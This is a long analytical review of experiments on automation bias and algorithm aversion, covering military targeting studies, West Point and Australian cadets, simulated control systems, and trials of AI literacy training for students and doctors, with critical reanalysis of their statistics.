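Both kinds of explanation raise approvals from 60 to 80, but the first increases wrong strikes by a third, while the second reduces them by two-thirds. To find out which kind they have, researchers need scenarios with known right answers, including some in which the AI is wrong, and must count correct and wrong approvals separately.

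The factors reported for Lavender show how a truthful explanation could mislead. Suppose that in peacetime 30% of militants and 3% of other people change address often. Militants are then ten times as likely as others to move often. During a war that drives most families from their homes, the figure might be 90% for both groups, and moving often would no longer help to identify militants. The explanation "changed address three times" would still be accurate, and an officer might well find it persuasive. The officer would also need to know how common frequent moves had become among civilians, which a list of reasons for suspecting one man does not show.

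A gap in approval between the AI's recommendations and the human analysts' can close because soldiers approve more of the AI's, or because they approve fewer of the analysts' once they see how thin the evidence is. The second would be a healthy effect of explanations, but it would not mean that soldiers had come to trust AI more. And if the additional data appeared only in the second experiment, another difference between the experiments could account for part of the change.

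### From a simulated strike to a war

Shereshevsky describes the work as a single study with clear limitations. The participants' choices killed nobody, and they faced no queue of targets or impatient commander. Another commenter on Schneier's blog wondered whether they behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. They may also have been wary, since the team designed the study after reports about Lavender had made AI targeting notorious.

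The most important limitation may be that participants in a short experiment have no time to build up trust in the system through habit. Kahn and colleagues quote a finding from Lyell and Coiera's review that people make more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. An analyst who has approved hundreds of recommendations without hearing of a mistake might build up that trust, and people who work in targeting never learn of many of their mistakes. The experiments are therefore better evidence about soldiers using such a system for the first time than about the officers who spoke to +972.

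The replica also told participants where their information came from, which by the Post's account the IDF's reports to senior commanders did not.

Even a strong aversion to AI-suggested targets might do little to limit the number of strikes. Going from 50 targets a year to 100 a day is a 730-fold increase, so if officers approved AI-suggested targets only half as often as human ones, they would still approve 365 times as many. In a related argument, Shereshevsky and his co-author Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem say that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and that armies have held back partly because they could find only so many. AI removes that limit, even if every target it finds is lawful.

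### Australian cadets and unreliable labels

In 2024, researchers at the Australian Defence Force Academy ran experiments that did have right answers. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, asked 81 officer cadets to act as gunners protecting a reconnaissance team from 500 metres away. The Australian Army's research scheme paid for the work. Its design differed from the Israeli one in almost every respect:

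| | Israeli experiments | Australian experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 2,015 military personnel | 81 officer cadets |
| Decision | Approve a strike or not | Shoot a person on video or hold fire |
| What varied | AI or human source, and expected civilian harm | Correct, incorrect or no AI label, and the person's appearance and object |
| What was measured | Approval | Whether the decision was right |
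| Main result | Less approval for AI, until participants saw more detail | No significant effect of the labels |

Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. The right decision was to shoot in half of the scenarios, where the person produced a rifle or a gun, and not to shoot in the rest, where the person produced a camera or a phone. The researchers added labels that imitated a commercial recognition system. When the first 54 cadets seemed to ignore the labels, the researchers suspected that the video was too clear, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27. The share of right decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still made no significant difference.

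The object mattered much more. In the clear clips, when the person wore military clothing and the label was wrong, the researchers' model gave a 94% chance of a right decision for a rifle and 32% for a camera. Cadets therefore shot the person with the camera about two times in three, and about four times in five in the blurred clips. The researchers attribute this to the camera's unusual shape.

The researchers also conclude that the cadets hesitated to shoot, but their own data contradict this. They report that 96.1% of decisions were right when holding fire was correct, and 68.9% when shooting was correct. Those figures fit the rest of the data only if they describe what the cadets chose, so that 96.1% of decisions to hold fire were right and 68.9% of decisions to shoot were right. On that reading, cadets fired in about 68% of the clear clips, though only half called for it, which means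 they were too quick to shoot and the labels did not prevent this.

The cadets had good reason to ignore the labels, because the experiment used as many incorrect labels as correct ones. A label that is right half the time gives no information about whether an object is a rifle or a camera, so ignoring it is calibrated trust. Many cadets said they stopped believing the labels after noticing the first mistake. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest using labels that are right 80% of the time in future, which would be a much better test of whether people rely on AI too much or too little.

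The sample was also small. In the clear clips, cadets were right 78.6% of the time with correct labels and 75.9% with incorrect ones. Each figure is based on about 216 decisions, and by a rough calculation the difference between them is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. In the blurred clips, cadets did slightly better with incorrect labels than with correct ones, which is almost certainly chance. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect. More cadets reported being influenced by the labels when the video was blurred, which hints at such an effect.

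Both sets of results are consistent with people relying on AI more when they have less evidence of their own. The cadets could see the person on a screen and look for evidence such as a rifle. An officer approving a strike from a headquarters often has only what the system provides, and someone looking at Lavender's score for a stranger has no comparable visual evidence.

The cadets had also received a little training, a ten-minute briefing on the limits of AI recognition. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suspect that telling the cadets the labels could be wrong led some to ignore them entirely. The experiment cannot confirm this, because every cadet heard the warning. If they are right, the warning stopped those cadets from using the labels but did not help them tell correct labels from wrong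 ones. A more useful lesson would have trainees compare many labels with the truth, in clear and poor visibility, until they knew when to trust the labels.

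## West Point cadets compared with the public

If general education about AI works, people who know more about AI should be better at judging when to follow it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested a more complicated version of this idea on about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries (the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia). They concluded that automation bias is most common among people who know a little about AI, and less common among those who know almost nothing or a great deal.

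### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's by looking at the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They first did five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then did ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. The pictures in the first five test rounds partly obscured the aircraft's features, and those in the last five were harder.

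After each answer, the participant usually received a recommendation from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep the answer or change it. The researchers described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task and others as still in testing. In about one round in nine, the participant received no recommendation, and the first answer was final.

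The advice was correct at random, about half the time, no matter how well tested the adviser supposedly was. The labels in the Australian cadet experiment were equally worthless on average, and many of those cadets noticed. People in this experiment had little opportunity to notice because the researchers gave feedback only in the practice rounds.

The participants also did little better than chance at the task, getting 53% of the practice rounds right on average when guessing would have produced 50%. This makes it harder to say who relied on the AI too much, because someone who has just guessed has good reason to switch when a thoroughly tested system disagrees.

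### The curve

Horowitz and Kahn gave each participant an "AI background" score from 0 to 1. The score combined answers to two quiz questions about AI, how much the person had heard or read about it, and experience such as programming or using applications that contain AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants got both quiz questions right.

They expected the scores to produce a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this theory, a person who knows nothing about AI is suspicious of it. Someone who knows a little feels able to judge it but does not know where it fails, and only people who know a lot can tell when to question it. The rates at which people changed their answers on the AI's advice followed this pattern:

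| Part of the score | Lowest | Peak | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined AI background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

These are predictions from a statistical model that holds other characteristics constant. They cover every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the curve measures willingness to follow AI. It would measure automation bias only if people at the peak also made more mistakes because of the AI.

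The right-hand side of the curve is also based on few people, since three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31. For a person with score x, the model adds 1.289x − 1.547x² to the logarithm of the odds of switching (the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching). This is greatest at x = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. The 16% at the end of the curve corresponds to a perfect score of 1, but the highest score in the paper's summary table is 0.86, for which the same formula gives about 19%. The pattern is statistically significant, but the data are much better evidence about the difference between knowing nothing and knowing a little than about experts.

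A less prominent result is better evidence that knowledge helps. Among people who had done badly in practice, Horowitz and Kahn measured how often changing an answer on an algorithm's advice improved it. The share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50% for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. Since the advice was right only half the time, those with the most background apparently learned something from the advice or the picture that others missed.

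Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers on the AI's advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a critique of the Dunning–Kruger comparison, cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. A short course may therefore lead officers to follow AI too readily if it leaves them overconfident about their understanding of it, or to ignore it if it leaves them overconfident about their own judgement.

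### The cadets' results

Horowitz and Kahn had argued that ordinary adults were a fair substitute for the military personnel who would do such a task, since there was no reason to expect the two groups to differ. They then tested this with Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains Army officers. *What is Human in Judgment?*, by Kahn and colleagues, reports the same experiment with 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. It compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

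The researchers had set out two opposite predictions. Cadets might lean on AI more than the public because the Army values speed and few officers understand the technology in depth. Or they might lean on it less because of their military training and their lessons on AI. The second prediction fitted better:

| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
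| Did not follow correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Average AI background, from 0 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Women | 28% | 57% |

The first three rows cover only those of the five easier rounds that included advice from an AI. In the harder rounds, the picture hid one feature completely, so participants could not always check the advice. This restriction was sensible because following wrong advice is more clearly a mistake when the evidence against it is on the screen.

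The difference between 3.9% and 9.0% is too large to be chance and is the main evidence that the cadets were less prone to automation bias. The difference between 44.4% and 45.1% is negligible. Kahn and colleagues had predicted that cadets would reject correct advice less often than the public, but concluded that this prediction had failed.

### What the regression adds

Cadets differ from the public in many ways, so Kahn and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how strongly each characteristic is associated with an error among people who are alike in the other measured characteristics. The model included AI background, trust in AI, practice score, age, sex and whether the person was a cadet.

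The coefficient for being a cadet was −0.937. Raising e (about 2.718) to that power gives an odds ratio of 0.39, which means a cadet's odds of following wrong advice were about 39% of those of a similar member of the public.

The model predicted an error rate of 18.2% for the public, which is equivalent to odds of 0.182 ÷ 0.818, or about 0.22. Multiplying by the cadets' odds ratio of 0.39 gives odds of 0.087, or a probability of 0.087 ÷ 1.087, which is 8%. The study's prediction for cadets is slightly higher, at 8.3%, probably because it averages over people with different characteristics. By the predicted rates, cadets erred about 46% as often as the public, not 39% as often, because the odds ratio compares odds rather than error rates.

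Both predictions are roughly double the raw rates of 3.9% and 9.0% because the regression includes only rounds in which the AI was wrong, while the raw rates divide the same errors by all rounds with AI advice. If the advice was wrong in half the rounds, the cadets made 20 errors in about 258 opportunities (7.8%) and the public made 143 in about 796 (18%), which is very close to the regression's predictions. The 8% and 18% rates are more useful to an officer who wants to know how often people accept an AI's mistake.

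The size of the cadets' advantage is uncertain. The coefficient has a standard error of 0.371, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 0.19 to 0.81. The cadets' odds of an error could therefore be anywhere from about a fifth to four-fifths of the public's. The estimate could not be much more precise, because cadets made only 20 errors and the same cadet could make several of them.

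### Correct advice that people did not need

Both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The way they counted aversion probably explains most of this result.

The study counted a person as following advice only if the person changed an answer to match it. Someone who identified an aircraft correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would not have counted. The study describes selecting rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but its total of 516 is too large for that. With five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, the 236 cadets would have had only about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The study therefore seems to have recorded many people who agreed with the AI as averse to it.

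If the AI was right in half the rounds, then 45% of all rounds is about 90% of the rounds with correct advice. An illustration shows how the same 90% can hide a large difference between the groups. Suppose that in 100 such rounds, people's first answers were right as often as in practice, and that both groups changed 10 wrong answers to right ones:

| In 100 rounds with correct advice | Cadets | Public |
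| --- | --- | --- |
| Right from the start | 77 | 52 |
| Wrong at first, then followed the advice | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong at first and kept the wrong answer | 13 | 38 |
| Counted as algorithm aversion | 90 | 90 |

On these assumptions, cadets accepted 10 of the 23 corrections they needed, and the public accepted 10 of 48. Cadets would then have been better at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, and the failed prediction would have been right. The true figures may differ, because people had less time in the test rounds than in practice and chance would have made the split between right and wrong advice uneven. Still, a fair measure of aversion would count only people whose first answer was wrong.

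Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is a proxy that cannot separate distrust of the AI from other reasons for keeping an answer, such as confidence in that answer. They also cite *Vincennes* as an example of how dangerous aversion can be, writing that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output. The ship's records do not support this account, since Aegis left the identification to the crew.

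The illustration also bears on whether the cadets were simply stubborn. They changed their answers less often than the public whether the adviser was a person or an AI. The overall rates are 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public in the study's text, but 14% and 23% in its summary tables. In both cases the public switched at least one and a half times as often. People who never change an answer cannot show automation bias in this experiment, however poor their judgement. But stubborn people would also miss corrections they needed, and the cadets seem to have accepted about as many corrections per round as the public while needing fewer, which is some evidence of discernment.

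Kahn and colleagues found that the adviser's testing status made more difference to cadets than to the public. Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when testing was still going on. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference to the cadets, whereas the Israeli soldiers in *Black Box Warfare* preferred human analysts.

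Considering how much testing a system has had is a good habit that officers could use with real equipment. But the cadets' attention to testing is weaker evidence of calibrated trust than the study suggests, because the advisers described as extensively tested were no more accurate than the others. The cadets were responding to a description, and a contractor's description of a new system may be wrong.

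### Whether West Point's teaching explains the gap

West Point selects its cadets from people who chose to apply, rather than being assigned students at random, so the cadets may have been more careful than the public before their first class. Participation in the survey was also voluntary. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, offering a very small amount of course credit, and 45% completed the survey. Cadets may concentrate harder on a survey from their course director than the public does on one from a polling company.

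The most obvious alternative explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. A person who can see that the wing tips are wrong for an enemy aircraft can reject a wrong answer without knowing anything about AI.

Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores in the regression, and the gap remained. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. Someone who correctly identifies three in four aircraft on average will get all five right about 24% of the time and two or fewer right about 10% of the time. Adjusting for such a noisy measure removes only part of the effect of skill, and some of the rest may appear as an effect of being a cadet.

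The regression also gives little evidence that knowledge of AI protected the cadets from errors. The coefficient for AI background was 0.069 (standard error 0.116), which is indistinguishable from zero and, if anything, points towards slightly more errors. None of the other measured characteristics predicted errors either, so these measures do not explain why the cadets differed from the public.

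The regression looked for a straight-line relationship, so it might have missed a curved one, such as the 2023 paper's finding that people with middling knowledge rely on AI most. Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets had moved further along that curve towards calibrated trust. But by the earlier paper's formula, switching peaks at a score of about 0.42, and the average cadet scored 0.41. The formula predicts that a cadet would switch slightly more often than a member of the comparison group, whose average was 0.25. This comparison is rough, because the two studies weighted the parts of the score differently and the raw averages in the first study peak at a lower score. Even so, the predicted switching rate ranges only from 16% to 25% across the whole curve, which is too narrow to explain why cadets made fewer than half as many errors.

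The surveys were also three years apart. The public answered in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the cadets in 2025, when many people had seen a chatbot confidently state something false. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology, that the average person probably still knows little about AI, and that the main difference between the groups is the cadets' training, which the date of the public survey does not affect. The first reply is convincing about people's ability to recognise an aircraft, but less so about their willingness to doubt an algorithm. Kahn and colleagues also write that some of the cadets' higher AI scores undoubtedly reflect the spread of AI tools since 2022, which suggests that the date mattered.

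The two groups also differed in nationality. The 702 members of the public came from nine countries, and the regression did not adjust for this. Comparing the cadets only with young Americans would have been fairer, but if the sample was spread evenly across the countries, it included only about 80 of them.

### What the cadets had studied

*Embracing the Future*, an article by Grazier in West Point's alumni magazine, describes how the academy taught cadets about AI around the time of the survey. All cadets, usually in their first year, take CY105, a computing course that covers the strengths and weaknesses of AI. In spring 2024, its instructors replaced the final programming project with one in which cadets make something with generative AI. One cadet played half of a cello duet and had AI compose and play the other half. Another used AI to program a robot that hunts rats.

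Third-year cadets who are not studying engineering or computer science take a further course, CY305, on the basics of building AI systems. A required philosophy course includes a laboratory session on the ethics of weapons that select their own targets. The academy also chose humans and machines as its theme for the 2024–25 academic year.

Some of this came too late to explain the results. The youngest cadet in the study was 21, so most had probably finished their first year before the new project began. Kahn and colleagues quote from West Point's *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* to show what all cadets learn, but according to the same page, the introductory AI course, AI105, became compulsory with the Class of 2029, which arrived after the survey.

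Making a duet with AI teaches a cadet what the tool can do, and the courses also discuss its limits. Grazier's examples do not include practice at deciding, within seconds, whether to overrule a machine's recommendation. If training did help the cadets, their military instruction in making decisions may have helped more than their lessons on AI. The study cannot separate the two effects, and the difference would matter to an army deciding which course to buy.

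Testing cadets on the day they arrive would be an easy way to help determine whether selection or training explains how they differ from the public. If new arrivals accepted as few wrong recommendations as senior cadets, selection would be the likelier explanation. If they did as badly as the public and improved each year, training would be more plausible, though aging and dropouts could also affect the results.

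### From the study to the headline

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the explanation as a finding. It describes West Point's academic theme, then states that this and other efforts "seemed to work". It also calls the adviser a chatbot, though participants received a one-line recommendation about an aircraft and did not converse with it.

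Cadets' net agreement that AI has beneficial uses was 87.7%, which is the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed. The article misreports this as the percentage who agreed. Cadets found AI both more exciting and more dangerous than the public did. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed.

Horowitz made a more cautious claim than the headline, telling Defense One that the study suggests training "could be effective" and that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the military. The study says that it cannot definitively prove that training made the difference, and that the cause is beyond its scope. Its conclusion makes the stronger claim that militaries with extensive training in decision-making and AI can reduce the risk of automation bias. The comparison with the public shows only that one group of future officers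 made fewer errors of one kind, although the broader claim may be true.

Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with sergeants, mid-career officers and members of other services. They also point out that procedures can require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who resists an algorithm's bad advice in a survey may still follow it under such procedures, as Patriot crews did when the Army taught them to trust the system without question.

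The experiment tested only commission errors. Participants could not revise their answers in the rounds without advice, so the researchers could not tell whether a lack of advice from the AI misled anyone. Automation bias also seems to vary in strength with the task, the display and who is accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A cadet who looks closely at every aircraft because the survey requires it may behave differently on a long watch with a system that raises an alert only when it detects a threat.

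Assuming that nothing is wrong because a system has raised no alert seems to have contributed to both the Minab strike and the *Gettysburg* shootdown. Researchers could adapt the aircraft task to test for this by showing participants a stream of aircraft and having the AI mark the ones it identifies as enemies, but miss a few. They could then count how many of the missed enemies each group caught.

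## Experiments that gave some operators training and others none

Kahn and colleagues could not separate the effect of West Point's teaching from that of selection. Random assignment solves this problem. If researchers choose at random who gets a lesson, the groups should otherwise differ only by chance, so a large enough gap in their errors is evidence that the lesson caused it.

A lesson can also reduce errors in a useless way, by teaching people to reject everything a machine proposes. A simple measure of calibrated trust is therefore the percentage of right advice that people accept minus the percentage of wrong advice they accept. Perfect judgement scores 100 points, and accepting everything or nothing scores zero.

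### Letting trainees see the machine fail

In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some of them saw the aid fail a few times during training. These trainees later checked more of the underlying readings before accepting a diagnosis, though some careless checking remained.

The effect of training on decisions is less certain. People who checked less were more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, but that is a correlation, and the experiment was too small to show much about errors. If each group had 12 people and a fifth of the untrained group followed the wrong advice, only two or three people would have made the error, and the trained group could have avoided it entirely by chance.

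A larger experiment in 2010 gave clearer results. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey asked 88 engineering students to supervise the life-support system of an imaginary spacecraft. When a fault occurred, a red light came on and a diagnostic aid displayed a diagnosis. Students could accept it at once or first check it by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. Every student had spent about four hours learning to find faults without the aid and had passed a test. The researchers also warned them to cross-check every diagnosis.

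They then randomly assigned half the students to a group in which the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly until the end of the session, when it gave both groups a wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen it fail before accepted this diagnosis (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%).

Only 11 students made the error, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. By Reichenbach and colleagues' test, chance alone would produce such a gap less than 3% of the time, but a common correction for small samples raises that to about 5%. There is stronger evidence that students checked more after seeing an early failure. Among students who worked for two hours, those who had seen one looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others. The difference lasted for the whole session, and the extra checking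 did not noticeably slow the students.

In this experiment the aid failed during the work itself, but an instructor could stage the same failure in training. The students could tell that the aid had been wrong, because a wrong repair left the alarm red. An instructor would have to give targeting staff that feedback.

About as many students followed the wrong advice after five correct diagnoses as after 20, although Reichenbach and colleagues had expected a longer run to make them more careless. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) likewise concluded in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that failures affect automation bias more strongly than reliable experience does. However, 20 correct diagnoses in two hours is very little experience compared with months of duty on a system that almost never fails.

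What people learn from a failure also seems to be narrow. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used a similar simulator with 23 engineering students. During training, one group worked with an aid that raised no alert for two of ten faults. The other group trained with a faultless aid and heard only that it might fail. In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and later gave a wrong diagnosis for a third:

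| Error in the test | Only told about failures | Had met missed alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Practice with missed alarms greatly reduced omission errors but did not reduce commission errors. In earlier work, the group had found the reverse. Students who had been given wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system any more closely when the aid gave no alarm. Lee and See argued that trust this specific is desirable in principle, but it means that a crew trained on false "hostile" labels may be no better prepared for a missile that the system fails to detect.

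As the second row of the table shows, the comparison group learned nearly as much from one real miss as the others had learned from training. The training's advantage was that operators experienced their first miss before the test. For an air-defence crew, having that first miss in a simulator instead of in combat could prevent a hit on the ship.

### Telling people about their own bias

Staging failures takes a simulator and time, so a warning would be easier if it worked. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested three kinds of instruction on 144 students, who worked alone or in crews of two. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced when they needed to press a button, but it missed six events that needed a response and gave six wrong directives. The students knew that the gauges and map were always right.

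One group was told that it could verify the aid's directives, and another was told that it must. The third was taught that people tend to rely too much on such aids, and learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Skitka also showed half the participants the word "Verify" beside each directive.

| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
| --- | --- |
| Can verify | 3.84 |
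| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Lesson on automation bias, and must verify | 2.59 |

The lesson on bias cut commission errors by about a third but had no effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same split in their published study of crews. One likely reason is that people can check a wrong directive when it appears, but nothing alerts them to a missing one, so they have to keep watching all the time. In another of Skitka's experiments, students with an aid missed 2.44 of six unannounced events, while students without one missed only 0.18. The aid had evidently led many of them to stop watching, and a few sentences about bias were not enough to change that.

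The statistical evidence for the lesson is weaker than reported. Skitka gives a test statistic of 12.8 for the difference among the three groups, but the reported averages and spreads, with 32 crews in each group, imply a value of about 3.8. A value that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so the lesson probably helped compared with ordinary instruction. But by the same figures, the difference between the "must verify" group and the group given the lesson on bias could easily be due to chance.

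The on-screen reminder did not reduce errors. Few experiments directly compare training with a change to the display, and in this one training worked better. However, the display change was very weak, because "Verify" appeared beside right and wrong directives alike and so did not show operators which ones needed attention.

Adding a second crew member did not help either, as crews of two missed as many events and followed as many wrong directives as people working alone. The co-pilots had to solve multiplication problems as well as watch the instruments, which is perhaps not so different from working in a busy combat information centre. Nobody had taught the pairs to divide up the checking or to challenge each other, so the result is weak evidence about crews that have practised doing so.

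Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits that they would have to answer for their performance. This made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but the experiment had not caused that feeling, and careful pilots may be more likely to report it. Commanders are therefore unlikely to change much by telling operators that they will answer for their mistakes.

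Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed this research and concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as beginners. They also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency (too little monitoring of a machine that usually works). Manzey had earlier helped to show that training reduces complacency, which is consistent with the review if "prevent" means "eliminate". Students who took Skitka's lesson on bias still followed 43% of the wrong directives, and two of the 44 students who had seen the spacecraft aid fail trusted it again when it was wrong.

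Some of the remaining errors were cases of "looking but not seeing". Of the 11 students who followed the last wrong diagnosis in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, five had opened every reading they needed, but four of those five seemed not to have taken in what they saw. Training should therefore also require trainees to say what the readings imply.

### Lessons about chatbots

Most general AI education is closer to Skitka's lesson than to a simulator, and recent trials suggest that it can backfire. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, asked 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to solve eight maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT. Half the suggestions were wrong. Nineteen students, chosen at random, first read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it wisely.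 The other 17 read only a short introduction.

| | Short introduction | Lesson on ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted wrong suggestions | 56% | 49% |
| Accepted right suggestions | 81% | 63% |
| Difference | 25 points | 14 points |

Acceptance of right suggestions fell by a statistically significant amount, but the fall in acceptance of wrong suggestions could easily be chance. The lesson therefore seems to have increased algorithm aversion without clearly reducing automation bias. The gap between the two acceptance rates shrank from 25 points to 14, though this change is also uncertain with so few students.

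With a more accurate AI, the lesson would prevent fewer wrong acceptances and cause more rejections of good advice. If 90 of 100 suggestions were right and students accepted right and wrong ones at the same rates as before, the lesson would prevent fewer than one wrong acceptance and cause about 16 rejections of good advice. Whether it would still be worthwhile depends on the consequences of those rejections. Rejecting a good target suggestion may delay an analyst by an hour, but a ship's crew that rejects a true missile warning may lose the ship.

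Rejecting a suggestion was especially risky in this experiment because students could not change their minds. After turning down ChatGPT's answer, a student had to choose from four answers that did not include it, even if the student then worked through the puzzle and found that ChatGPT had been right. Students who were given the lesson read it for only about four minutes on average, and afterwards they did not report knowing significantly more about ChatGPT's limits than the other students did.

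Peters and Scharlau also tested plain warnings, with similar results. They gave people AI advice on classifying geometric shapes and lowered its quality during the experiment. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse, according to TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, an announcement from the researchers' own programme.

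Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru describe an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a brief warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced over-reliance. In another, by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested an animation and a set of images on Australian adults without a university education. Both made people less willing to ask ChatGPT risky health questions and left their willingness to ask safer ones unchanged. An instructor would want this selective effect, but the researchers measured people's stated intentions rather than their behaviour.

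The difference may be that a warning that an AI fails on unfamiliar data gives people a reason to doubt some answers more than others, whereas "be sceptical" applies equally to all of them. A general warning can still help when checking is easy, as it was for Skitka's students, who only had to glance at a gauge. Checking a maths puzzle means solving it, and a student who cannot do that has to guess whether to accept the answer. This problem of verification complexity suggests that warnings will do least for targeting staff whose evidence is hardest to check.

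Practice seems more promising than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils discussed common faults in AI answers, then worked in small groups. They predicted whether a question would get a good answer from the AI, asked it, judged the answer and revised the question. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a question for each problem, and half of these questions left out information that the chatbot needed.

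| | No workshop | Workshop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted a poor question | 67% | 52% |
| Accepted a good question | 79% | 74% |
| Asked a follow-up after accepting a poor question | 28% | 59% |

The pupils who had attended the workshop were more wary of poor questions but not much more wary of good ones. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got slightly higher final scores. The workshop had not used science problems like those in the test, so some of what the pupils learned transferred to a new task.

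The evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial because Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and they may have been less keen than those who took it. The difference between the effects on poor and good questions could also be due to chance. Still, the workshop had a large effect on one behaviour, asking follow-up questions. Pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and use of AI did not reliably predict their behaviour or scores, so an army should not judge an AI course by asking officers how much they learned.

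### Doctors and a traffic light

Two trials in Pakistan tested people with more expertise and a much longer course. The first, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran from June to August 2025 with doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 of them diagnosed six imaginary patients and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate, serious errors scored significantly lower than those whose advice had none.

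The doctors were therefore still susceptible to bad advice after twenty hours of lessons. The trial cannot show whether the lessons helped, because every doctor had taken them. It may also overstate the harm from bad advice, because the comparison group received good advice rather than none, and some of the gap could be the benefit of that good advice.

The second trial kept the training and changed the display. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 AI-trained doctors to see ChatGPT-5.1's advice either alone or with a note on ChatGPT's accuracy in standard tests and a rating for each case. The rating, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light, averaged the judgements of three AI models from different families. Three of the six cases contained deliberate errors.

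Doctors who saw the additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small or considerable. Unlike the word "Verify", the traffic light changed from case to case, which gave doctors a reason to check some answers more carefully than others. But Qazi and colleagues tested the two additions together, so the light may not account for all of the improvement.

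A targeting display could use a similar light, but it would be another automated output that operators may trust too much. Three models that read the same outdated database entry, like the one for the school in Minab, would probably all show green. A light based on the age of the latest image, or on the number of independent sources, would avoid that failure.

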